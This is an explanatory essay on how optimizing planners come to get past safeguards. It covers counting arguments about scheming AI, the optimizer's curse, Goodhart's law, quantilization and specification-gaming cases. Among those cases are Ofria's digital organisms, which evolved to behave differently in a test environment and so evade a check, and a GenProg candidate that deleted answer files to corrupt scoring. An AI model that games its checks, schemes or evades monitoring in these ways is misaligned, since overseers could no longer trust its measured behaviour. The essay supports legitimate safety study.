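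Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, raises this objection in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He asks which probability distribution Bensinger has in mind, and why it should describe how neural networks learn better than how people do. Any process that generates plans can be described as a random draw with some bias, so the description alone predicts nothing. He also doubts that a difference from human learning is enough to expect dangerous plans, because people's learning biases differ without making them mortal enemies, and networks trained on human data pick up some human-like biases. Another commenter accepts these points but thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects things to go well. This commenter suggests rewording the claim to say that people's plans reflect human biology and culture, which large neural networks lack, so the networks'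 plans should differ from ours far more than one person's plans differ from another's. The reworded claim is about particular planners instead of the set of all writable plans.

Bensinger writes that current machine learning is on track to produce something more like randomly sampled plans than the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he adds in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that people feel safe with the plans they encounter because those plans are weak or because humans made them, and that neither reason will hold indefinitely for AI.

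Alex Turner, who co-wrote two of the papers on power-seeking, made a more general objection in January 2026. His *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues against the slogan that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about the minds of AI systems. Turner holds that nobody can predict bad outcomes without taking a position on how an AI will tend to select plans. He doesn't argue that AI systems are safe or that they won't select dangerous plans. In the comments, he accepts that "psychology" may be an awkward word for how an AI will make decisions.

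This objection applies to claims about plans. We can't tell from the count of 51,689 schedules what the depot's program will do, because that depends on how it draws and scores schedules. When people can read a program's code, they can look up both, and the objection is a reason to do so. The objection is harder to answer for a trained system.

### Counting plans and counting goals

The fullest criticism of counting arguments addresses a related argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. He has argued that training might produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. He reasons that very many different goals would lead an AI to scheme and still earn high reward, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn as much. So, other things equal, he thinks we should take the possibility of schemers seriously.

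*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody. A neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers must choose among functions that assign one of 19,999 sums to each of 100 million pairs of numbers. In an experiment the paper cites, the training set contained 992 problems. Nearly all functions that get those 992 right are wrong almost everywhere else, so by the same kind of counting the network should memorise its examples and fail on new ones. But the trained networks do well on new problems, and wider networks usually do better than narrow ones, although they can express more bad functions. Researchers have found bad networks by deliberately rewarding failure on separate test data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and they were often close to the networks that ordinary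 training finds.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Any event has a 50 percent chance if the only outcomes we count are that it happens or doesn't. Dice land evenly on their six faces because people make them that way, but if we gave equal probability to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect to see many dice balanced on their corners.

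The parody only counts against claims about what training produces, because it shows that training doesn't sample evenly from all the functions that fit the data. A programmer could write the depot's program to sample schedules evenly, and then the probability of drawing a schedule that removes the lock would equal the share of schedules that do so. The criticism of indifference applies more broadly, to anyone who counts plans without saying how a planner draws them.

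Belrose and Pope also imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for *N* ways to carry out an operation, has a classifier estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. As *N* grows, they expect the system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to propose hacking the server or blackmailing the administrator, because the classifier learned from past operations and gives its lowest scores to plans that mention checking and cleaning.

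This thought experiment applies to plans only for a certain kind of score. The classifier judges how similar a plan is to past plans and doesn't predict what would happen if staff carried it out. The depot's program predicts the points each schedule would earn, so a schedule that removes the lock gets credit for the extra solvent. The example is also a reason to check where the candidates come from. If a language model rarely proposes blackmail, such plans will be rare among its candidates, even if there are endless ways to write one.

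Carlsmith's reply, posted under the essay, defends a looser version of his argument. If we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, Carlsmith thinks we should give substantial probability to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob spent another day playing golf, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. That tells us something about Bob's taste in leisure, but Carlsmith doubts that it should change our guess about the restaurant much. Similarly, he thinks it was reasonable to expect networks to memorise before anyone had checked, and that finding out they don't leaves open whether they scheme. He would give up the counting argument if someone showed directly that training favours other goals.

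Matthew Barnett agreed that counting is weak evidence, but he objected to the words "no evidence" in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* and to the essay's conclusion that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Evan Hubinger argued that the essay makes a basic mathematical mistake about how to reason from simplicity and counting. In a LessWrong thread on the essay, Carlsmith pointed out that his estimate is for goal-directed models trained on long and varied tasks. Turner had mainly objected to the idea that a large model trained only to predict text would become a schemer. Turner allowed that training an AI aggressively on outcomes may well produce lasting reasoning about consequences.

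This exchange is about which goals a system will have after training. The depot's managers wrote the score themselves, so the exchange doesn't show whether plans that remove the lock are common. It does matter for a trained planner, because the goal affects both which plans help and how training shapes the plans the system tends to propose.

### Depth depends on guidance

A search may quickly find a plan that gets past a safeguard even if such plans make up a tiny share of the plan space. Suppose a plan needs eight particular steps in order, and the planner has ten choices at each step. A blind search has a one in 100 million chance of finding the plan on any single try. If the score improves after every correct step, the planner can find the steps one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, or 80 in all. The table gives the cases in between.

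| The score shows progress after | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| every step | 80 |
| every second step | 400 |
| every fourth step | 20,000 |
| the last step only | 100 million |

So a plan's depth doesn't measure how safe people are from it unless they also know what guides the search.

At the depot, a search that changes one day at a time and accepts only improvements can get stuck before it finds the plan that removes the lock. Suppose it starts from the best schedule that leaves the lock alone, which earns 100 points. Replacing the first day with the removal order lowers the total to 90. Each later day that switches to 4 tonnes of solvent then adds 2 points, so the total passes 100 only after six of those days have also changed. The search would therefore never leave its starting schedule. If it instead starts from a schedule that orders 4 tonnes of solvent every day, which earns only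 60 points with the lock on, replacing the first day with the removal order raises the total to 108.

The way the program draws its schedules can matter even more. The earlier example of a narrow search supposed that one schedule in a million removes the lock and then beats 100 points. If the program picks each day's action at random from all 16, with equal chances, an exact count gives one in about 53 million. If the programmer tells the program to consider only full bays, an obvious shortcut when every tonne earns points, each day has 6 options and the share rises to one in about 4,500. A search that scores 9,000 schedules would then probably find one, even though the programmer never mentioned the lock.

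The list of commands from the random-plan example shortens the search in a similar way. There are only 25,600 pairs of commands, and one of them is to order the removal and then ship 4 tonnes of solvent for nine days. A planner that computes shadow prices can identify which restriction is worth loosening from the price of 1 point a tonne on the solvent limit. A planner that draws its candidates from a model of human writing starts with what people have written about removing locks, so it may propose a job with many steps as a single familiar idea.

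### What software security has measured

Software security is one of the few fields that have counted ways around restrictions. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's makers meant to prevent, and a large program is a rich domain in Arbital's sense. Companies pay people to report vulnerabilities, which the companies then fix. The fewer vulnerabilities there are, the more often different searchers will find the same ones, and the larger the share each fix will remove.

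In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris measured how often a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. The rate across their whole dataset was 12.7 percent, above the 1 to 9 percent reported in earlier work. It was 10.8 percent for Google's Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system between 2016 and 2017. For both products, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

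These are corrected figures. Press reports on the first version of the study, including The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, said that 15 to 20 percent of the vulnerabilities were rediscovered within a year. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) reported two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*, though they say the revised results are largely in line with the original ones.

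A study by the research organisation RAND found much less overlap among zero-days, which are flaws that a product's makers don't yet know about. According to CyberScoop, other people had found and published 0.87 percent of them after 90 days and 40 percent after 14 years. The Hill puts the figure at about 6 percent after one year. On average, a zero-day lasted 6.9 years before someone discovered it, made it public and fixed it. Lillian Ablon of RAND warned that the researchers could count only public discoveries, so other governments may have found some of the same flaws and kept them secret.

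The overlap between two teams' finds can show roughly how many flaws there are. If the teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the share of the first team's finds that the second team also found is about the share of all flaws that the second team has found. A rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent would then mean that the other searchers had found about one flaw in eight. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, both teams find the easy ones, and the overlap makes the total look smaller than it is. Fixes have the opposite effect, because nobody can rediscover a flaw after it has been removed, which lowers the overlap and makes the total look larger.

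*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the browser Firefox and Chromium, the project behind Chrome, concludes that finding and patching vulnerabilities has a clear benefit because it makes it harder for attackers to find one. It uses the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard a vulnerability is to find. It also suggests that the companies behind the browsers encourage more searching in development releases, before most users have the software.

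These studies suggest that there are many flaws, most of them hard to find, and that fixes can use up the smaller number of easy ones. That supports Arbital's claim that rich domains contain many neighbouring routes, but not the idea that patches achieve nothing. However, the figures come from people searching with the tools of their time, and a searcher with different guidance could find some of the hard flaws easily. The figures also don't apply to a planner with so few possible actions that its managers can check every one.

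For planners in between, the same method gives a rough test of assumption 5. The depot's managers could ask two teams to separately list every free-text order that would let more than 2 tonnes of solvent leave in a day. If one team lists 20, the other lists 15 and 3 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. The teams would have found 32 of these and missed about 68.

That estimate can be far too low. Suppose each team has an 80 percent chance of thinking of each of 10 obvious ways, and a 2 percent chance of thinking of each of 490 obscure ones. Each team would list about 18 ways, and about 6.6 would appear on both lists. The formula would then give a total of 48 instead of the true 500, and the managers could reasonably think they had found more than half.

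## Calculate what a wider search brings to the top

Assumption 6 is that the search is wide enough, and that plans which get past the safeguard score high enough, for one of them to rank first. The previous section covered what share of the plans a search proposes get past the safeguard. Given that share, we can calculate how often one of them ranks first.

### The best of *n* plans

Suppose a planner draws *n* plans at random, and each has a probability *F*(*v*) of scoring *v* or less. The best plan scores *v* or less only if all of them do, which has probability *F*(*v*)^*n*. When *F*(*v*) is below 1, this probability shrinks as *n* grows, so the best plan becomes more likely to score above *v*. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses the formula to show that the best of several plans scores higher on average than a single plan.

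If plans' scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 10 plans scores 1.54 on average. That average rises to 2.51 for the best of 100, 3.24 for 1,000, 3.85 for 10,000, 4.38 for 100,000 and 4.86 for a million. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, because the tail of a normal curve thins out faster at higher scores.

### One plan in 10,000

Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 gets past the safeguard and that all such plans have the same score. The scores of the other plans, which I'll call ordinary, follow the normal curve above. The table shows how often a plan that gets past the safeguard ranks first.

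| Plans scored | If such plans score 3 | If they score 4 | If they score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost never | 46% | 63% |
| 100,000 | almost never | 4% | 97% |
| 1 million | almost never | almost never | 75% |
| 10 million | almost never | almost never | 6% |

If a plan that gets past the safeguard scores 5, it nearly always ranks first when a search of 100 or 100,000 plans draws it. A search of 100 seldom draws such a plan, but a search of 100,000 draws about ten. A search of 10 million usually also draws an ordinary plan that scores above 5, so an ordinary plan ranks first. If the plans that get past the safeguard score only 3, this happens in much smaller searches. The best of 10,000 ordinary plans is almost certain to score above 3, so it ranks first even when the search has also drawn a plan that gets past the safeguard.

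A formula shows what decides the outcome. Let *p* be the share of plans that get past the safeguard and *t* the share of ordinary plans that score higher than they do. The chance that one of them comes first is very nearly

(1 − e^(−*np*)) × e^(−*nt*).

The part in brackets is the chance that the search draws at least one, and the rest is the chance that no ordinary plan beats it. Plans that get past the safeguard therefore usually come out on top when *n* is well above 1/*p* and well below 1/*t*. For a score of 5, that means between 10,000 and about 3.5 million plans. For a score of 3, 1/*t* is only about 740, so an ordinary plan is likely to score higher before the search has drawn any plan that gets past the safeguard. At a score of about 3.72, *p* and *t* are equal, and the chance that a plan that gets past the safeguard comes out on top never exceeds 25 percent, however many plans the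 search draws.

### Ceilings and families of plans

A normal curve has no highest score, but most real problems do. If no ordinary plan can score above 5, *t* is zero, and the chance approaches 100% as the search widens. A safeguard that lowers the planner's score limits how high plans that respect it can score. At the depot, no ten-day schedule that leaves the lock alone earns more than 100 points, however many schedules the program tries.

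Once the depot's program has found the 100-point schedule, a wider search can therefore raise its score only by finding a schedule that removes the lock. If the program considers only full bays, about one schedule in 4,500 removes the lock and beats 100 points. A search of 1,000 schedules then has a 20 percent chance of finding one, a search of 9,000 an 86 percent chance, and a search of 20,000 a 99 percent chance.

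Plans that get past a safeguard also vary in quality. Removing the lock raises the scores of a whole family of schedules, some well planned and some wasteful. Suppose the family has the same normal spread as ordinary plans but averages 3 points higher. It still makes up one in 10,000 of all plans, but it makes up a third of the plans that score above 4, 89 percent of those above 5 and 99 percent of those above 6. In this case ordinary plans never overtake the family at higher scores, because the 3-point lead matters more as scores rise.

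A family with a lead of 1 point also comes to dominate the top scores eventually, but only in an extremely wide search. It would make up less than 3 percent of plans that score above 6, and only about one ordinary plan in a billion scores that high. Unless the family has a large lead or ordinary plans' scores have a low ceiling, a wider search mostly finds better ordinary plans.

### Plans that work and plans the planner misjudges

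The score in these calculations is the planner's prediction. A plan might score 5 because it would work that well or because the planner's model is wrong about it, and the table is the same in both cases. A more accurate model would stop the planner from choosing a plan it had merely overrated, but would make it more likely to choose a plan whose advantage is real.

A planner that misjudges its options may get past a safeguard even when it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose removing the lock takes three days, so that over ten days the program earns at most 84 points, against 100 for leaving the lock alone. The program knows its routine shipments well and predicts the 100 points correctly. It has little experience of maintenance work, so its prediction for any job that removes the lock is 84 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. A single job has a 2.3 percent chance of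 looking better than leaving the lock alone. If the program compares 30 different jobs with independent errors, the chance that at least one looks better is 50 percent, and with 100 jobs it is 90 percent. The program ranks plans by its predictions, and assumption 2 is true of those predictions even though it is false about the depot.

### The optimizer's curse

This is a case of a general result about decisions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased.

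Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so the estimate minus the true value is at least as large for A as for B. Since the estimates are right on average, this difference averages zero for B and must average zero or more for A.

Their example has three options, each worth exactly 0, whose independent estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. With four options it averages 1.03, and with ten it averages the 1.54 calculated above. Real differences between the options reduce this error. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original article gave 0.22 for this case. After a reader pointed out the mistake,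 Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced it to their simulation and reported that disappointment falls much more slowly with separation than they had thought. With true values 2 apart, the average disappointment is still 0.21.

An error that affects every option equally doesn't change which one ranks first. If the depot's program overestimates the price freight customers will pay next week, every schedule that relies on freight looks better by a similar amount. Smith and Winkler give the example of research projects whose estimates all depend on the same guess about technical success. They expect positive correlation between errors to reduce the disappointment and negative correlation to increase it. Shared errors help less when a planner compares an ordinary plan with one that gets past a safeguard, because its prediction for the second plan depends on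 things that don't affect the first, such as how inspectors respond.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The chooser starts with an expectation of what such options are usually worth, and adjusts it towards each new estimate only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies. Suppose jobs that remove the lock are known to be worth 84 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the program's errors are known to have a standard deviation of 8. The weight on a new estimate should be 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2. A job estimated at 104 points should therefore count as 88, and the program leaves the lock alone. It would choose the job only if the estimate were above 164.

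Ben-Haim asks where these starting probabilities should come from. They are hard to get here, because the depot has probably never removed the lock, and the program has the least experience with the plans for which it most needs them. The managers can at least check for the curse by scoring the winning plan again with a second model whose errors are independent of the first model's. With ten worthless options, the winner's first estimate averages 1.54 and its second averages 0, whereas a plan with a real lead keeps it. Running the same model twice wouldn't work, because it would probably repeat its error.

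### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government relies on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A planner's score is such a measure whenever it differs from what people want. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways these measures can fail into four kinds.

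Regressional Goodhart describes the same effect as the optimizer's curse. The score equals the true value plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, the score follows the true value over the range people have observed but diverges from it further out. For example, the depot's records might show that more solvent means more profit, but only because they cover days with 2 tonnes or less, when the fumes never built up.

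Causal Goodhart arises when the score and the goal are correlated without one producing the other. The depot's fume gauge reads low on safe days, but a plan that moves the gauge next to an open window lowers the reading but not the fumes. Adversarial Goodhart requires other people who can exploit the score. A contractor who knows the program hires whoever promises to finish soonest has a reason to promise one day for a three-day job.

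A wider search makes the regressional and extremal kinds worse fairly mechanically, because it encounters more errors and reaches further from familiar plans. How much worse depends on how the errors are distributed.

### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve. More exactly, the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. If value and error both follow normal curves with the same spread, a very high score is probably about half value and half error. But if the error has a heavy tail and the value doesn't, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error on a plan of ordinary value.

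*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of both claims for a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. The result concerns the average true value of plans that score above some bar, as the bar rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, this average falls back to the average for all plans. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit too.

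They also ran an experiment with artificial scores. For each *N* from 1 to 65,536, they drew *N* options, kept the one with the highest score and recorded its true value, repeating this 100 times for each setting. For all but one type of error, true values varied twice as much as errors, which gives a correlation of about 0.89 between score and true value. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising with *N*. With heavy-tailed errors of moderate size, it rose and then began to fall at an *N* of around 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. They place the sixth peak near 100,000, beyond the largest *N* they list, so the experiment as described can't show its decline. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never noticeably raised the winner's true value.

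If the errors have heavy tails and are as likely to affect one plan as another, then by the reasoning behind the theorem, a wide enough search favours no kind of plan, because a fixed lead makes no difference next to an enormous error. If one plan in 10,000 gets past the safeguard, the top plan from such a search would get past it about once in 10,000 searches, as if the planner had chosen at random, even if getting past it is a real advantage.

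But errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the 99 percent of plans that resemble past ones and 3 for the 1 percent that don't. Of the plans that score above 4, 97 percent are unfamiliar. If a planner has only ever operated with its safeguards on, plans that remove them are unfamiliar too, and a wide search will favour them only because the model's errors about them are larger.

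### How selective a planner can afford to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask when a score stops being useful among the plans it ranks highest. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between score and true value drops to zero among the top plans, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, so that aiming for a still higher score does harm.

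The strong case can occur when errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. For example, if true values lie between 0 and 1, the density of errors falls as *x* to the power −3.5, and the bar is a score of 2, then by their formula the plans that clear the bar score 2.67 on average if their true value is 1 and 3.33 if they are worthless. A worthless plan needs a larger error to clear the bar, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more it overshoots on average.

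As a rule of thumb for errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of plans than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value across all plans. With a correlation of 0.9, a planner should narrow its selection no further than roughly the top half. With 0.99, it can narrow to the top 14 percent, and it needs 0.99995 to select the top 1 percent safely. A planner that takes the best of 9,000 plans is selecting about the top 0.01 percent.

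These limits depend heavily on the tails of the distributions. With normal values and errors and a correlation of 0.99, the analysis suggests that the score stays informative until selection reaches about one plan in 50 billion. If true values also follow a power law, trouble can start later than the rule of thumb implies. In one case, the rule would put it at one plan in 256, but it appeared only at about one in 4 million. If true values have a heavier tail than the errors, it doesn't appear at all.

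El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system that learns what a user likes. The designers' measure used the right formula for the user's satisfaction but underestimated how much the recommendations would change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best version achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the version that the measure ranked first achieved 986. The example was built to have this flaw, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple example as compelling evidence. But it shows that a measure can correlate well with true satisfaction across all the candidates and still rank a poor one first.

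Nearly all of these results assume that errors are independent of true values. Kwa and colleagues think that real scores often violate this assumption. They tested two reward models, which predict how much people would like a piece of text and provide the score used to train language models. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous test, and a search for extreme inputs found only small gains. Yet earlier work had found that training too hard against reward models makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true quality depend on each other, and construct a case in which only mediocre options have errors. Selection then can't raise the average true value above a mediocre level, even though the errors are normally distributed with an average of zero.

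*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption for two families of distributions. It also redefines the terms to depend mainly on what happens to the true value, which is what matters when deciding whether to search more widely.

| Outcome | Average true value as the bar rises | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | reaches its maximum, and the score stays informative | heavy-tailed values, light-tailed errors |
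| Benign | reaches its maximum, although the correlation fades to zero | normal values and errors |
| Weak | stays below its maximum | light-tailed values, independent heavy-tailed errors |
| Strong | falls to its minimum | exponential values, with the largest errors on the worst options |

When true values and errors are normally distributed, dependence between them changes the amounts but not the outcome, as long as true values vary more than errors. If their variances are *a* and *b* and their covariance is *c*, a share (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) of a very high score comes from true value. With variances of 4 and 1 and no dependence, that share is 80 percent. It falls to 71 percent if the covariance is 1, so that errors tend to raise the scores of good plans, and rises to 100 percent if the covariance is −1.

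The outcome is worse in the strong case, and it goes against the usual advice to worry most about the heaviest tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi assumed that large errors occur mainly on options of low value, and found that the average true value then falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. With the scale of the errors set to 1 and a bar at 10, the average is about 1/100 if the density of the errors falls with the cube of their size, and about 1/1,000 if it falls with the fourth power. Predicting what a wide search will do therefore requires knowing which plans tend to have large errors, as well as the shape of the error's tail.

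### Picking at random from the top share

A planner doesn't have to take the top plan. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method called quantilization. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a competent person might propose, ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top share *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't take crashes into account. The highest-scoring plan might cause a crash, while a random plan from the best 1 percent of a trader's ideas probably wouldn't.

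Every plan in the top share becomes 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and every other plan becomes impossible. This guarantees that no plan or group of plans becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If every plan does either some harm or none, the expected harm rises by at most the same factor, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

We can apply this to the case where one plan in 10,000 gets past the safeguard and scores 5. All of these plans rank near the top, so the planner reaches the upper limit of the guarantee. The last column gives the average score of the top share of ordinary plans, to show how much caution lowers the score.

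| Share picked from | Chance of a plan that gets past the safeguard | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 3.37 |
| Top 0.01% | nearly 100% | 3.96 |

A planner that takes the best of 100,000 plans gets past the safeguard 97 percent of the time. If it had only ordinary plans to choose from, its choice would score about 4.4 on average. Picking from the top 1 percent instead lowers that average by about 1.7 points and reduces the chance of getting past the safeguard to 1 percent.

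A search of *n* random plans has a similar limit, because drawing *n* plans makes any given plan at most *n* times as likely to appear, and the planner can choose only from the plans it has drawn. Taking the best of 100 therefore also gets past the safeguard at most 1 percent of the time. The LessWrong forum post *when to use quantilization* describes a further result of Taylor's, that no method achieves a higher expected score than quantilization if designers cap the factor by which any plan's probability can rise.

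Limiting how far a planner departs from its base distribution on average gives no such protection. Developers often set this kind of limit when training language models by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a planner raises the probability of one plan from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a factor of 10 million, the divergence is only about 0.15, compared with 4.6 for picking from the top 1 percent. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores in the base distribution have a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. To test this in training, they added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a small language model's reward. Despite the penalty, the model ended up repeating "the" a very large number of times, and its reward passed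 a billion.

Quantilization's guarantee covers only one choice. A planner that makes a new pick from the top 1 percent every day, with a 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguard each time, has a 45 percent chance of getting past it at least once in 60 days. Choosing a single 60-day plan would keep the chance at 1 percent if plans that get past the safeguard were as rare among 60-day plans in the base distribution as among one-day plans. Also, if the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, picking from a very small top share does no worse than picking from the base distribution, but little better.

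The limit on risk depends on the base distribution. If a person's own plans would remove the lock one time in 10,000, picking from the top 1 percent limits the risk of removal to 1 percent. If the managers instead use a program that writes its own candidates, and one in ten of those removes the lock, then even when they pick from the top 10 percent, the chosen plan could remove the lock every time.

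## Compare with evolutionary and black-box search

Evolutionary search scores a population of candidate designs, discards the worst, makes slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats. Engineers use it to design circuits, robots and software. It is a black-box method, so it learns only each candidate's score. Most versions have no model of the world to predict what a candidate will do, so they build or simulate it and measure the result. Malice or cunning can't explain the outcome, which makes these searches a useful test of whether selecting for a score is enough by itself to find ways around safeguards. They also tend to meet assumption 4 automatically, because a measured score already includes the effect of every restriction in force.

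In many of the best-known cases, though, the score rewarded something people didn't want, and no limit ruled it out. Only a smaller number of cases test the argument directly, because in those, people had set a limit that kept scores down and the winning candidates got around it.

### Flawed measures

In 1983, Douglas Lenat described Eurisko, a program that searched for heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries. It scored each rule's worth and raised the score when the rule helped produce something valuable. One new rule soon had almost the highest score possible. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of contributors. Since the rules could change Eurisko's code, including any check he might add, he moved a small part of the code where they couldn't change it.

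In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a chip that software can rewire, scoring them by how well they told a high-frequency signal from a lower one. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a perfect circuit appeared after 5,000 generations, but it worked only at the lab's temperature and depended on quirks in that chip's manufacture. Performance fell when Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, probably because of subtle electromagnetic effects between them. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some of the high-scoring circuits generated no signal and instead worked as radios, amplifying signals from nearby computers.

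Neither experiment had a rule against using temperature or radio waves. The plan space was larger than the experimenters had assumed, because a physical chip has properties that its circuit diagram leaves out. Managers might make the same mistake about assumption 5 if they relied on the manual to judge what the depot's program could do.

Lehman and colleagues collected many cases of simulated evolution producing high scores in unintended ways. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead of evolving legs, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some high scorers were towers that never moved. He then scored the distance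 between the ground and the block that had started lowest, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung their foot into the air. They improved the jumping score almost tenfold, and Krcah found out why by watching them.

Errors in a simulator can also raise scores, much as errors in a planner's model do. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring it by how little stress the landing caused. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, and Feldt suspected the simulator because he knew the problem was hard. Some solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. They would have been terrible on a real carrier, and a better simulator would have removed their advantage.

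GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it, and scores each candidate program by the tests it passes. One test for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. Like a plan that removes a monitor, the deletion interfered with the scoring, but selection did not favour it because candidates that had deleted nothing scored just as well. The researchers noticed because many perfect scores appeared at once, and when they inspected the programs, they found them still broken.

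### Ofria's organisms

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University wanted to know how digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for a computer's resources, adapt to high mutation rates. Some organisms could perform computing tasks that made their code run faster, which let them copy themselves faster. To separate this benefit from resistance to harmful mutations, he tried to stop copying rates from rising.

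Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population.

Copying rates held steady at first and then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms that had spread stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the system let them through. In the main population, they copied faster than their ancestors had.

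The system deleted mutants that copied faster in the test and kept any that could copy faster but happened to behave differently there. The test therefore selected for organisms whose speed it couldn't measure, without any organism needing to know that a test existed.

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main population, so that organisms could no longer recognise the test. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards.

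A random evasion like this would be a poor plan for the depot's program if detection ended its run. In Ofria's system, detection removed one mutant and the search went on, as if the depot's managers refitted the lock after every attempt. If a test catches nine in ten mutants of some kind and 50 of them arise, the chance that it catches them all is about half a percent. A single survivor that copies faster than its neighbours can then take over the population.

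Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because the method no longer relied on a separate test in which an organism could behave differently.

All six assumptions held here. The deletions kept copying rates below what was possible (assumption 1), and faster copying brought an advantage within a few generations (assumption 2). Selection depended only on surviving copies, with no penalty for evading the test (assumption 3). The deletions affected which organisms left copies, so selection responded to them (assumption 4). Organisms could respond to their inputs, which made evasion possible (assumption 5), and the run was long enough for evaders to appear and spread (assumption 6).

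### Language models that propose the changes

Until recently, most evolutionary searches altered candidates at random. In newer systems, a language model rewrites the candidate program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores it, and the best programs are rewritten again. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, as does OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on it.

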